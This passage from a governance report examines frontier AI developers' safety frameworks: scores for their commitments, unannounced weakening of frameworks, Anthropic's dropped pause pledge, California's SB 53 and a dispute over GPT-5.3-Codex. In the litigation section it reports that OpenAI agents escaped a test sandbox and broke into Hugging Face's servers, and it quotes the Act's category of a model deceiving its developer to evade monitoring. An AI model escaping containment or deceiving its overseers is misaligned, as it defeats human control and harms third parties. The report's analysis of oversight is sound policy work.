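| G42 | February 2025 | 24% | – |
| Meta | February 2025 | 21% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 20% | 77% (Google) |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 18% | 67% |
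| NVIDIA | February 2025 | 16% | 50% |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | 16% | – |
| Magic | July 2024 | 11% | – |
| Naver | June 2024 | 10% | – |
| Cohere | February 2025 | 8% | 43% |

The eight companies in both studies rank in a similar order. But both teams scored what companies chose to publish, so a company that publishes a lot will do well on both measures whatever happens inside it. The similar rankings therefore do not show that companies with better policies behave better.

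The White House scores are therefore a poor guide to conduct. A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, and the companies had agreed to publish evidence under only one commitment, on public reporting. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, but some may have kept their security measures private to avoid helping thieves. The average for that commitment was about 17%. Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9%, which cannot be right if eleven companies scored zero and no other company met more than two of the three indicators. Some high scores are just as misleading. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, largely because half of them made no models that produce either and received the points automatically.

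Even a perfect score would not show that the promise had changed what a company did. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but had good commercial reasons to do so anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it without the commitment.

### Changes that developers did not announce

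A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. Zhu collected all public versions of the twelve companies' frameworks that could be found, and any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. Seven companies had issued at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions commitment by commitment, producing 710 entries.

Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly the company was bound, what it would disclose or what the consequences would be. Rewording alone did not count. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

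For example, suppose a developer materially changes ten commitments. Its changelog accurately describes four of the changes, covers three more with the phrase "updated security requirements", which doesn't show whether they became stricter or looser, and omits the other three. The silent revision rate is 60% on Zhu's strict reading, which counts both the vague and the omitted changes, and 30% on the lenient reading, which counts only the omitted ones.

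The actual figures were close to those in the example. In their accounts, developers failed to identify 64% of material changes on the strict reading (95% confidence interval 59 to 69%) and 30% on the lenient one (26 to 35%). The table gives the results for each revision. "Weaker" includes commitments that the company removed or moved to another document.

| Revision | Material changes | Weaker | Stronger | New | Not identified (strict) | Not identified (lenient) |
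|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 (April 2025) | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version (February 2026) | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
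| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 (July 2026) | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions (2025 and 2026) | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Some of the unannounced changes were important. OpenAI had promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. Version 2 of its framework kept only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned the change. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. It dropped the number, and its announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened". Meta, by contrast, stated that it had changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

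Zhu found nine cases in which companies changed a framework without giving it a new version number. Most of the changes corrected spelling or formatting, but in March 2025 Meta narrowed the scope of its framework from models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones to only those that exceed them.

#### Did most changes weaken the frameworks?

Of the existing commitments that companies materially changed, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If those count as improvements, 48% of all material changes weakened a framework. Of the roughly 540 commitments in the earlier versions, about 43% became weaker, 14% became stronger and 43% stayed materially the same. Whether a framework as a whole became weaker depends on how much the new commitments are worth, which Zhu did not try to measure.

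Zhu also coded a commitment as weaker if parts of it moved in both directions. Leaving those cases out reduces the 75% to 70%.

Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings in their accounts. Zhu interprets this as decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense, in which an organisation displays the rules it adds and says less about the ones it loosens. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%, so companies were about as likely to mention the subject either way, but less likely to make clear that a commitment had become weaker. Zhu does not claim that anyone intended to hide this, since the people who write a changelog may be keener on the new measures they worked on.

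Longer explanations did not help much. Anthropic published over 14,000 words about version 3.0 and still left two thirds of the changes unidentified on the strict reading. Accounts with more separate items tended to identify more changes, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. A redline, which marks every edit in the text, is the only form that leaves nothing out, but it does not show which edits matter. Anthropic published a redline for its next revision, from 3.0 to 3.1, that marked all five material changes, while the company's written summaries left two of them unidentified.

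California's SB 53 now requires a large developer to publish a justification when it materially modifies its framework, but does not require it to list the commitments it has changed.

#### How far to trust the figures

Zhu was the only human who coded the commitments. Claude coded them first, using rules Zhu had written, and Zhu then reviewed about a third of the entries individually and spot-checked the rest. Three further runs of the same model differed from Zhu's coding on 249 entries, so Zhu reconsidered them. This lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30% and the strict rate from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on where the coder draws the line between a vague mention and none.

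Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 entries. They agreed almost perfectly with Zhu on which changes were material, but their agreement on whether the company had announced them was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even a tentative conclusion. Most disagreements were over changes that one coder considered announced and another only partly announced. The models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%, so the disagreement hardly affects the overall finding.

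All the models came from Anthropic, whose two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes behind the main figures. A check by people or by another company's model would help test for bias, and Zhu has released the materials needed for this.

The rate also depends on how finely the coder divides the text. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, he found that developers had failed to identify 49% of the changed sections on the strict reading. There is also no comparison with other industries, and a factory's changelog for its safety manual might be no better.

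### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the central pledge of Anthropic's original policy was to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next safety level.

Anthropic weakened this pledge in two stages. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced the general promise to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's 4,700-word account of the revision. Version 2.2 still included a narrower promise to pause the training of comparable models until the company's security was good enough.

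Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, and this time said openly that it was giving up firm commitments to act alone. Version 3.0 replaces the promise to pause training with a passage on what Anthropic will do if it is in the lead. The passage applies when the company has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

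Suppose Anthropic and a rival are both three months from training a model that could help novices make biological weapons, and neither has adequate security. Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised to pause training once the model became comparable to one that needed ASL-3 security. Under the new passage, it has no duty to delay, because its rival is about to have the same model.

#### The company's reasons

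In the announcement quoted by Zhu, Anthropic describes its new promises as "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable in the current environment". The company said it preferred to admit the difficulty and restructure the policy before its models reached the higher safety levels. It said it would continue to describe the risks it thought the whole industry had to address together. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore opens with recommendations for all developers and covers the company's own plans separately.

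A serious argument for this is that a pause by one company does not stop the others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. If careful companies stop and careless ones continue, the most capable models could have the worst protections. There is also some value in developers being honest about whether they would pause, because a government that relies on a promise to pause may neglect to make other plans.

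Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also contains 26 new commitments. The company must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and the policy provides for outside reviewers to examine these reports. The reports could tell the public more about what Anthropic does than the old pledge did.

#### The case against

A pledge to pause matters most when a rival is close behind, because that is when a developer has the most to lose by pausing. The new passage removes the duty to pause in that situation. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a lead, and its managers will be under commercial pressure when they make that decision.

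Stelling and colleagues report a wider worry about such clauses, which also appear in other companies' frameworks. If each company sets its standards by what its competitors do, one company that lowers its safeguards gives all the others a reason to lower theirs. Each can then truthfully say that it adds little to the total risk, even as that risk keeps growing.

Anthropic changed the policy before its models reached the higher levels, so nobody will find out whether it would have kept its original promises at those levels. The promises were easiest to keep during the years they were in force, which were also the years when the company earned a reputation for making them.

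Defenders can fairly reply that the old pledge was never absolute, since version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked them. But that defence weakens the case for voluntary frameworks. If competition makes demanding promises unrealistic, companies will keep the promises that are easy to keep, as Coglianese and Lazer's model of planning would predict.

#### What publication achieved

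Because Anthropic published its policy, anyone could compare versions 2.2 and 3.0 and see the retreat. Anthropic also explained its main decision at length. Stelling and colleagues criticise xAI and Google DeepMind for weakening commitments without clear justification, and cite Anthropic's revision as evidence that companies can be more open.

Anthropic's list of versions includes redlines for 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, the largest revision. On the strict reading, the company's explanation did not identify 58 of the 86 material changes. It did not mention that Anthropic had dropped its promise to keep a list of other abilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that its commitments on security audits had moved to a separate compliance document, where they became less specific.

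It is much less clear that publication prevented any company from weakening its commitments. Neither Zhu nor Stelling and colleagues describe a company that restored a commitment after outsiders noticed its removal. But if a company keeps a promise because it fears criticism, the only trace is an unchanged sentence. Zhu found more than 200 unchanged sentences, and nobody can tell how many would have survived in a private document.

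Zhu's data provide weak evidence against the idea that having to explain changes in public restrains companies. Among companies that published explanations, 78% of changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 65% at xAI, which never published one. Because xAI is the only company in the second group, differences between the businesses could easily account for the gap.

The threat of exposure may also have been too small to matter until recently. OSHA's press releases improved safety at neighbouring firms because an outsider had found the violations and named the employer. The Midas Project, a non-profit, had been logging companies' unannounced changes to their AI frameworks, but nobody had measured them systematically before September 2026, so a developer that loosened a commitment in 2024 or 2025 had little reason to expect anyone to count it.

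## California's SB 53 and other laws requiring AI safety frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, made safety frameworks, which had been voluntary, a legal requirement for large AI developers. xAI was not fined when it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the test results it had promised to share, but a large developer that did the same today would be breaking the law. The evidence from the law's first year consists of legal texts, companies' published frameworks, a public complaint and a lawsuit. It shows what companies wrote and how officials responded, but very little about what changed inside the companies.

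### Who needs a framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards that total. Only "large" frontier developers need a framework, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

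A start-up with revenue of $50 million that trained such a model would have lighter duties. It would have to publish basic facts about the model on release, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the Act's fines apply only to large developers, so the start-up could not be fined under it for neglecting these duties.

The Act requires frameworks to cover only catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot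 that harmed thousands of people by giving them bad medical advice in separate conversations would fall outside the definition.

### What the Act requires

A large developer must write a framework, implement it, comply with it and publish it prominently on its website. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its models internally. The Act is a clear example of management-based regulation because it sets no thresholds and prescribes no safeguards.

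The developer may redact the published version where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The Act does not define "material". The deadline also seems to let a developer loosen its rules on 1 March, release a model under them on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March, too late for critics to influence the release.

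With each new model, the developer must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow the framework. Outsiders can then compare what the company says it did with what it promised. The developer must also assess the risks of using its models internally. It sends summaries of those assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see them.

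The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents. A developer must report one within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
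- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

This list is narrow. A developer would not have to report the theft of its model's weights if the thieves had not yet hurt anyone.

Finally, a large developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. This ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

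Breaking any of these rules carries a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. Only California's Attorney General can sue to collect the fine. A separate part of the Act protects employees who report violations, but a member of the public who thinks a company has broken its framework can complain but not sue.

### A broken promise becomes a violation

The Act's main innovation is to make a company's failure to follow its own framework a violation in itself. California could already sue a business for deceiving the public, but under SB 53 it does not have to show that anyone was misled or harmed. A developer would violate the Act if, for example, its framework promised that outsiders would test every model for a month and it gave them only a week.

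California can fine an AI developer for skipping a step it promised to take, even if the model turns out to be harmless. Federal OSHA, by contrast, does not normally fine an employer whose only violation is missing paperwork. California's approach makes sense for disasters that have never happened, because a regulator that waited for evidence of harm would act too late.

The Act is much weaker on verification. It does not require an audit or assign any agency to inspect developers. The framework must explain how the company uses outside assessors, and each model report must state how far they were involved, but the company decides how much access to give them. By contrast, meat plants in 2000 had a federal inspector on site, including plants that broke their food safety plans. The Attorney General will mostly have to rely on developers' disclosures, employees' reports and subpoenas.

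### Does the law encourage weaker promises?

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason not to make it. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to promise four weeks of outside testing before each release, and thinks there is a one in five chance that a rival's launch will tempt it to skip the tests. The promise then carries an expected fine of up to $200,000. If the developer instead writes only that it "may consult outside experts where appropriate", it faces no expected fine, because it can hardly break that commitment.

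However, $200,000 is trivial for companies this large, and even the full $1 million is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company that needs a framework. The fine alone therefore gives a company little reason to write vaguely, or to keep a promise when four weeks' delay would cost $10 million in sales. The Act has no rule for counting violations, so a court might multiply the fine for a repeated breach. A company may also fear the publicity of a lawsuit more than the fine.

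Several parts of the Act make it harder to retreat into vagueness:

- A developer has to address all ten subjects, so it cannot simply leave out its thresholds.
- It has to justify material changes in public, which could embarrass a company that weakens its framework just before a release.
- The model reports must describe what the company did, so weak testing may become visible even if the framework promised nothing better.
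- The ban on misleading statements also covers what a company tells journalists or customers about its management of catastrophic risk. A developer with a vague framework would be taking a legal risk if it boasted elsewhere about its strict safeguards.

None of these rules sets a minimum standard of safety. A developer could lower every threshold in its framework, truthfully explain that it did so to keep up with competitors, and still comply with the Act.

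The legal minimum can also replace a stricter promise. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, the longest interval SB 53 allows between reviews. According to Zhu, Microsoft described this in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without mentioning that the reviews would become less frequent. xAI's framework of December 2025 would accept a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. In June 2026 xAI replaced that limit with a general statement that it would judge whether each risk was acceptable.

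These examples do not show that companies generally weakened their frameworks more after the law took effect. In six revisions before 2026, 78% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% in six later revisions. These figures offer little support for the theory that legal liability makes companies promise less. They are not strong evidence against it either, because the Governor signed the Act in September 2025 and companies could have prepared for it in their last revisions of that year. The mix of companies also differs between the two periods.

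### Europe, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since taken up the idea, with some differences. The European Union already had its own approach in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

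The table compares California, the EU and New York on the five duties that a law on safety policies can impose.

| Duty | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for companies that sign | Yes, for large developers |
| Distribute to staff | No duty to give staff the framework, only a notice of their right to report | Encouraged as good practice | No specific duty |
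| Publish | Yes, with redactions | Not in full | Yes, with redactions |
| Implement | Yes, and breaking the framework is a violation | Yes | Yes |
| Verify | No audit; the developer reports on itself | The EU's AI Office receives the framework and each update | No audit; the developer reports on itself |

The EU's approach gives the regulator more information than California's does, but gives the public less. Zhu explains that a company that has signed the Code must give the AI Office each update to its framework within five business days. The company must also include a changelog that states how and why the framework changed, whereas California requires only a justification. With both versions and an explanation, the AI Office could work out which commitments had become weaker.

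Confidentiality may also encourage companies to be more specific, because a developer can tell the AI Office exactly how it protects its model weights without helping a thief. But it also makes oversight depend heavily on the AI Office. If the Office's staff are too few or too cautious to challenge a weak framework, journalists and rival companies can't do so instead, because they can't read it. Massachusetts accepted a similar drawback when it kept firms' plans for reducing toxic chemicals confidential.

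New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet been enforced. It closely follows California's SB 53, so a company that already complies with SB 53 will probably have to change little in its framework.

Illinois's SB 315 addresses the main weakness of the Californian model by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Pennsylvania's audits of safety committees let researchers identify which firms followed the scheme's rules, and annual audits of AI developers could show for the first time which companies follow their frameworks. They can do this only if the auditors are able to examine practice as well as documents, and if someone outside the company sees the findings. Coglianese and Lazer's warning also applies, since auditors paid by the companies they examine are likely to be somewhat lenient.

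### What developers published

SB 53 does not appear to have led any developer to publish its first framework. All twelve companies in Zhu's collection had published one by February 2025, seven months before the Governor signed the law. But several companies rewrote their frameworks or added a new document around the time the law took effect, as the table shows.

| Date | Developer | What it published |
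|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, a new document |
| 30 December 2025 | xAI | Frontier AI framework, replacing its Risk Management Framework |
| February 2026 | Microsoft | Revised framework |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 7 April 2026 | Meta | Version 2, with a new title |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Version 3.1 |
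| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, a companion to its Preparedness Framework |
| 30 June 2026 | xAI | Revised framework |
| 7 July 2026 | Naver | Version 2.0 |
| 24 July 2026 | Anthropic | Version 2 of its Frontier Compliance Framework |

Amazon, Cohere, G42 and NVIDIA had published no new versions of their safety frameworks since February 2025, and Magic had made only a minor correction to its own since July 2024. Some of these companies may fall below the Act's thresholds for revenue or computing power.

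xAI's rewrite of December 2025 looks like a response to the law. The company finished it two days before the Act took effect, and its new title used the Act's own term, "frontier AI framework". Zhu found nine material changes, of which five were new commitments, three made existing ones stronger and one made an existing one weaker. The revision of June 2026 was very different. It made 24 commitments weaker and 10 stronger, and added 10.

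#### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear risks, and loss of control of a model. It sorts the capabilities relevant to each risk into tiers and explains how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents.

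Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its compliance framework. It describes the framework as its way of meeting SB 53 and other regulations, and the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that may go further than the law or differ from it. This separation reduces the pressure to promise less, because a company can make ambitious promises in its voluntary policy without worrying that it could be fined for each one it breaks.

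The drawback is that the law may not cover the most important promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training by changing its voluntary document. Outsiders now have to work out which document contains a promise to know whether it is legally binding.

A court might not accept this division. The Act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which also seems to fit the Responsible Scaling Policy. If the policy is not legally a framework, Anthropic might be free to break it, but falsely claiming to follow it could still violate the Act's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk.

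Anthropic has also made changes to its compliance framework hard to check. It issued four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but when Zhu collected the documents, the first three were no longer on the web portal that hosts them. According to the changelog, which was still there, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four categories in March, its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical or biological weapons in June, and the threshold for automated research again in July. Anthropic wrote that the changes better matched its view of the threats, but the entries do not show whether any threshold became stricter or looser, and readers cannot check this without the old versions.

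The Act requires a developer to publish its current framework but does not explicitly require it to keep old versions online. This is a serious omission, because someone who suspected that Anthropic had broken its framework in April 2026 would need the version that applied then. Unlike the Attorney General, a journalist or watchdog group could not demand a copy.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

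The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the model was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework requires special safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

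OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). OpenAI had given this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. It said that indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, showed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. The company said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

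OpenAI weakened its answer by conceding that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work, and argued that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before releasing the newer one. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

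If high cybersecurity risk alone triggers the safeguards, OpenAI's only defence would be that it had put them in place. If the safeguards apply only when that risk is combined with long-range autonomy, the case would depend on whether OpenAI's indirect tests were good enough to rule out such autonomy. The Attorney General would have to prove the violation, so doubt about either the framework's meaning or the tests would favour OpenAI.

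Good faith might not protect OpenAI, because the Act's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to the ban on misleading statements. A company that sincerely misread its own framework could still have failed to comply with it, although a court might consider the violation less serious and impose a smaller fine.

The dispute also shows how much a company gains from unclear wording. OpenAI settled the meaning of its rule in a document released with the model, after it had decided how to treat that model. The Act required OpenAI to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days if this changed the rule, but not if it only clarified it. Zhu's collection contains no later version of the Preparedness Framework, though OpenAI's companion document of May 2026 may address this.

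The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No finding or penalty from the complaint has become public.

### Investigations and lawsuits

No fine under SB 53 had been reported by December 2026. California sued OpenAI that November, but news reports describe claims under older laws.

The lawsuit followed a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face's servers. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena. His office was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Cheng (2026) reported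 in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta also said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Bonta filed the lawsuit on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about the safety of its testing, and that its conduct was a public nuisance. No court has ruled on either claim.

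OpenAI responded that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

The lawsuit could still involve SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. The state could argue that a breach of SB 53 was an unlawful practice, though the news reports do not mention such an argument.

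The older laws may suit the case better. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, whereas SB 53 provides only a fine when a company breaks its framework. The Hugging Face attack also does not fit the Act's definition of a critical safety incident well. No deaths or injuries have been reported, and the attack happened during a test. It might count if the agents deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, but the state would also have to show that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

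The fines under the older law are much smaller. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. In its complaint, the state cites OpenAI's own statement to Bonta's office that agents had escaped the company's control more than 80 times in tests. If a court counted 80 of these incidents as separate violations, the total would be $200,000 per defendant, a fifth of what a single serious violation of SB 53 could cost.

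The case also shows how much the state depends on companies for information. The figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI, and Bonta's office says it does not know the full scale of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. If the allegations are true, California's disclosure rules did not give officials a clear view of the company's testing before the attack, or even four months after it.

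### Federal attempts to override state law

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could pass a statute that ends the requirement for safety frameworks. The California Department of Justice counts three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, all of which Attorney General Bonta opposed. In 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, but it can direct federal officials to challenge one in court. None of these efforts is known to have overridden SB 53.

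In September 2026 the leaders of six large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with Trump that commits them to "robust internal controls". The accord is voluntary, so it does not replace the duties in SB 53. The same month, California Attorney General Rob Bonta and attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate large AI developers. A federal law might add to California's rules or replace them, depending on how Congress wrote it.

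The possibility that Congress will override SB 53 may already affect companies, because a developer that expects an override has less reason to build an expensive compliance system. New York, Illinois and the EU still give it other reasons to build one.

### How much the law has changed

The duty to write and publish a framework added little to what the leading companies were already doing. The Legislature acknowledged in the Act that major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but complained that some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient.

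SB 53 clearly led developers to write some new documents. Anthropic wrote its compliance framework to comply with the law, and the timing and title of xAI's rewrite suggest the same motive. But the EU's requirements explain some of this activity too. Anthropic also uses its compliance framework to meet other regulations, and Microsoft's new review interval is also the longest the EU Code allows. All the leading developers were subject to both sets of rules at about the same time, so there is no comparison group to separate their effects.

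The law may also have prevented companies from abandoning their frameworks. A large developer that deleted its framework now would be breaking the law, whereas in 2025 it would have faced only criticism. This protection could become valuable if competition intensifies, but nobody can observe how many companies would have abandoned their frameworks without it.

There is no public example of a company delaying a release, adding a safeguard or changing a test because SB 53 made the company's framework binding. Companies may have made such decisions privately. The closest thing to a test was GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI released the model and defended its reading of the rules.

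The Legislature was most concerned about developers with poor reporting, so xAI is a better test of the law than Anthropic or OpenAI. xAI's record is mixed. It replaced its framework just in time for the Act, and most of the changes were additions or improvements. Six months later it made 44 material changes, and Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other account of them. If the Act covers xAI, which seems likely, and the changes were material in the legal sense, the company had to publish a justification by 30 July 2026. It may have published one that Zhu did not find.

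Failing to publish a justification for changing a safety framework would be one of the easiest violations of SB 53 to prove, because the Attorney General would need only the two versions of the framework and their dates. Proving that a company had skipped a promised test would require evidence from inside the company. Cal/OSHA's inspectors faced a similar choice and mostly cited employers for missing documents, and injuries did not fall.

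## What AI developers tell their own staff

California's Attorney General is unlikely to find out that an AI developer skipped a promised test unless an employee tells him. Employees can do that only if they know what the company promised, and they are more likely to do it if they won't lose their jobs or savings. The evidence comes mostly from companies' policies, their survey answers and the text of SB 53, so it shows what the policies and the law provide for employees, but very little about what employees know.

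### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad agreements not to criticise the company or disclose information about it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). The ban on criticism had no end date and applied even to facts that were already public. A former researcher could have broken the agreement by pointing out that OpenAI had weakened a safety commitment, even if anyone could confirm the change by comparing two published documents.

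The Information called the policy "under-the-radar", which suggests that many employees learned of it only when they left. OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. A few weeks later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about serious risks from AI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough.

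A second dispute followed in July. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, insiders complained that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to prevent such reports.

OpenAI (2026) dates its anonymous Integrity Line, a formal channel for raising concerns, to April 2024, a month before the exit agreements came to light. An employee could have reported a danger through the line and then, on leaving, had to choose between keeping her shares and being free to criticise the company for ignoring the danger.

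In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. OpenAI's three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) allowed staff to report violations of the company's own AI safety policies as well as violations of the law. A year later, OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's survey *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that it used non-disparagement clauses only where an employee and the company had agreed not to criticise each other. Its confidentiality clauses could still limit what staff told the public, but not what they told regulators.

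### How OpenAI handles a concern

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a revision published in January, separates misconduct reports from AI safety concerns. If an employee reports misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, and an investigator then gathers documents and interviews the people involved. If an employee reports an AI safety concern, the compliance team reviews whether the right people made the decision in question with enough information. The team can pass the concern to senior leaders or a board committee, but OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

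A breach of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's frontier safety framework, could count as either a safety concern or misconduct under the policy. The policy lists such a breach as an example of a safety concern, but it also treats violations of AI law, and intentional violations of the company's AI safety policies, as misconduct. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own framework, so any breach now seems to count as misconduct.

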